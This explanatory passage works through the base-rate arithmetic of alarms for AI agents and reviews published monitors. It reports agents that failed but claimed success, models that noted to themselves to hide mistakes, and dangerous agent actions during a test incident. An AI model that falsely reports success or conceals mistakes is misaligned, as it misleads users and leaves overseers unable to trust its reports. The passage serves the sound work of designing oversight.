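A good check can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 fails silently, and that a check catches 90 per cent of these failures but also flags 2 per cent of healthy runs. Among 100,000 runs, 100 fail and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 healthy runs. Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts are real, or about 4 per cent. In general:

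**Share of alerts that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *h* is the share of failures that the check catches, and *f* is the share of healthy runs that it flags. The table changes one number at a time from the first row.

| Runs that fail | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged | Alerts per 100,000 runs | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
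| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 2,088 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% | 2,098 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.2% | 290 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 90% |
| 6% | 90% | 2% | 7,280 | 74% |

Catching every failure hardly helps, but reducing false alarms helps a great deal. The failure rate in the last row is roughly the share of simulated customer-service runs in which Advani found that the agent failed but claimed success. When failures are that common, the same check is quite reliable. As a developer makes an agent safer, failures become rarer, so a larger share of the check's alarms will be false.

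Whether 4 per cent is acceptable depends on how long an alert takes to check and how serious the failure is. If a person needs five minutes for each one, the 2,088 alerts take 174 hours, or just under two hours for each real failure. That would be a poor use of time for misfiled invoices but well worth it for a break-in at a government portal. Flagged runs are 43 times as likely to contain a failure as runs chosen at random.

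The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on scale. A person who delegates ten tasks a day would get about 76 alerts a year, of which three would be real. Many people would put up with one alert every five days. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. At a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, one billion healthy runs would produce 20 million false alarms, which no security team could read. A developer needs a far lower rate than a user does, and may have to accept a check that misses more.

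Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alerts most when the checks make independent mistakes. If two checks with the original figures were fully independent, together they would catch 81 per cent of the failures and flag only 0.04 per cent of healthy runs, so about 67 per cent of the alerts would be real. But an unusual, harmless run may well trigger both. If the second check also flags half of the healthy runs that the first one flags, only 7.5 per cent of the alerts are real.

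### How well such checks have worked

Published tests of these signals usually measure only part of what a user would need to know. The simple check for repeated commands in *Confident and Wrong* detected endless loops very well, but it would not detect a wrong answer.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The reviewer was off during the tests because OpenAI had disabled several safeguards to measure what the models could do. The result suggests that a suitable alarm already existed. But all of these runs came from a known incident, so this check didn't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

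Another OpenAI monitor looked for summaries in which a model told itself to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. Mediafax reports that it found this in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. If these figures count every alert, the monitor wrongly flagged at most about 0.27 per cent of Astra's harmless summaries, far below the 2 per cent in the example above. The figures do not show how many cases the monitor missed.

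A user's reactions can also signal a failure. OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. This signal is useful for choosing which conversations to examine, but too weak for an alarm. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contained a violation, the chance would be only about 2 in 1,000 for those in which the user's mood worsened. The signal would also miss cases where the user was pleased with a false report of success.

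Who receives an alert can matter as much as how accurate it is. In the tests of silent tool failures described earlier, the monitor's warning went to the agent, and most of the answers were still wrong. A monitor that held back the answer or notified the user directly would not have depended on the agent to pass on the warning.
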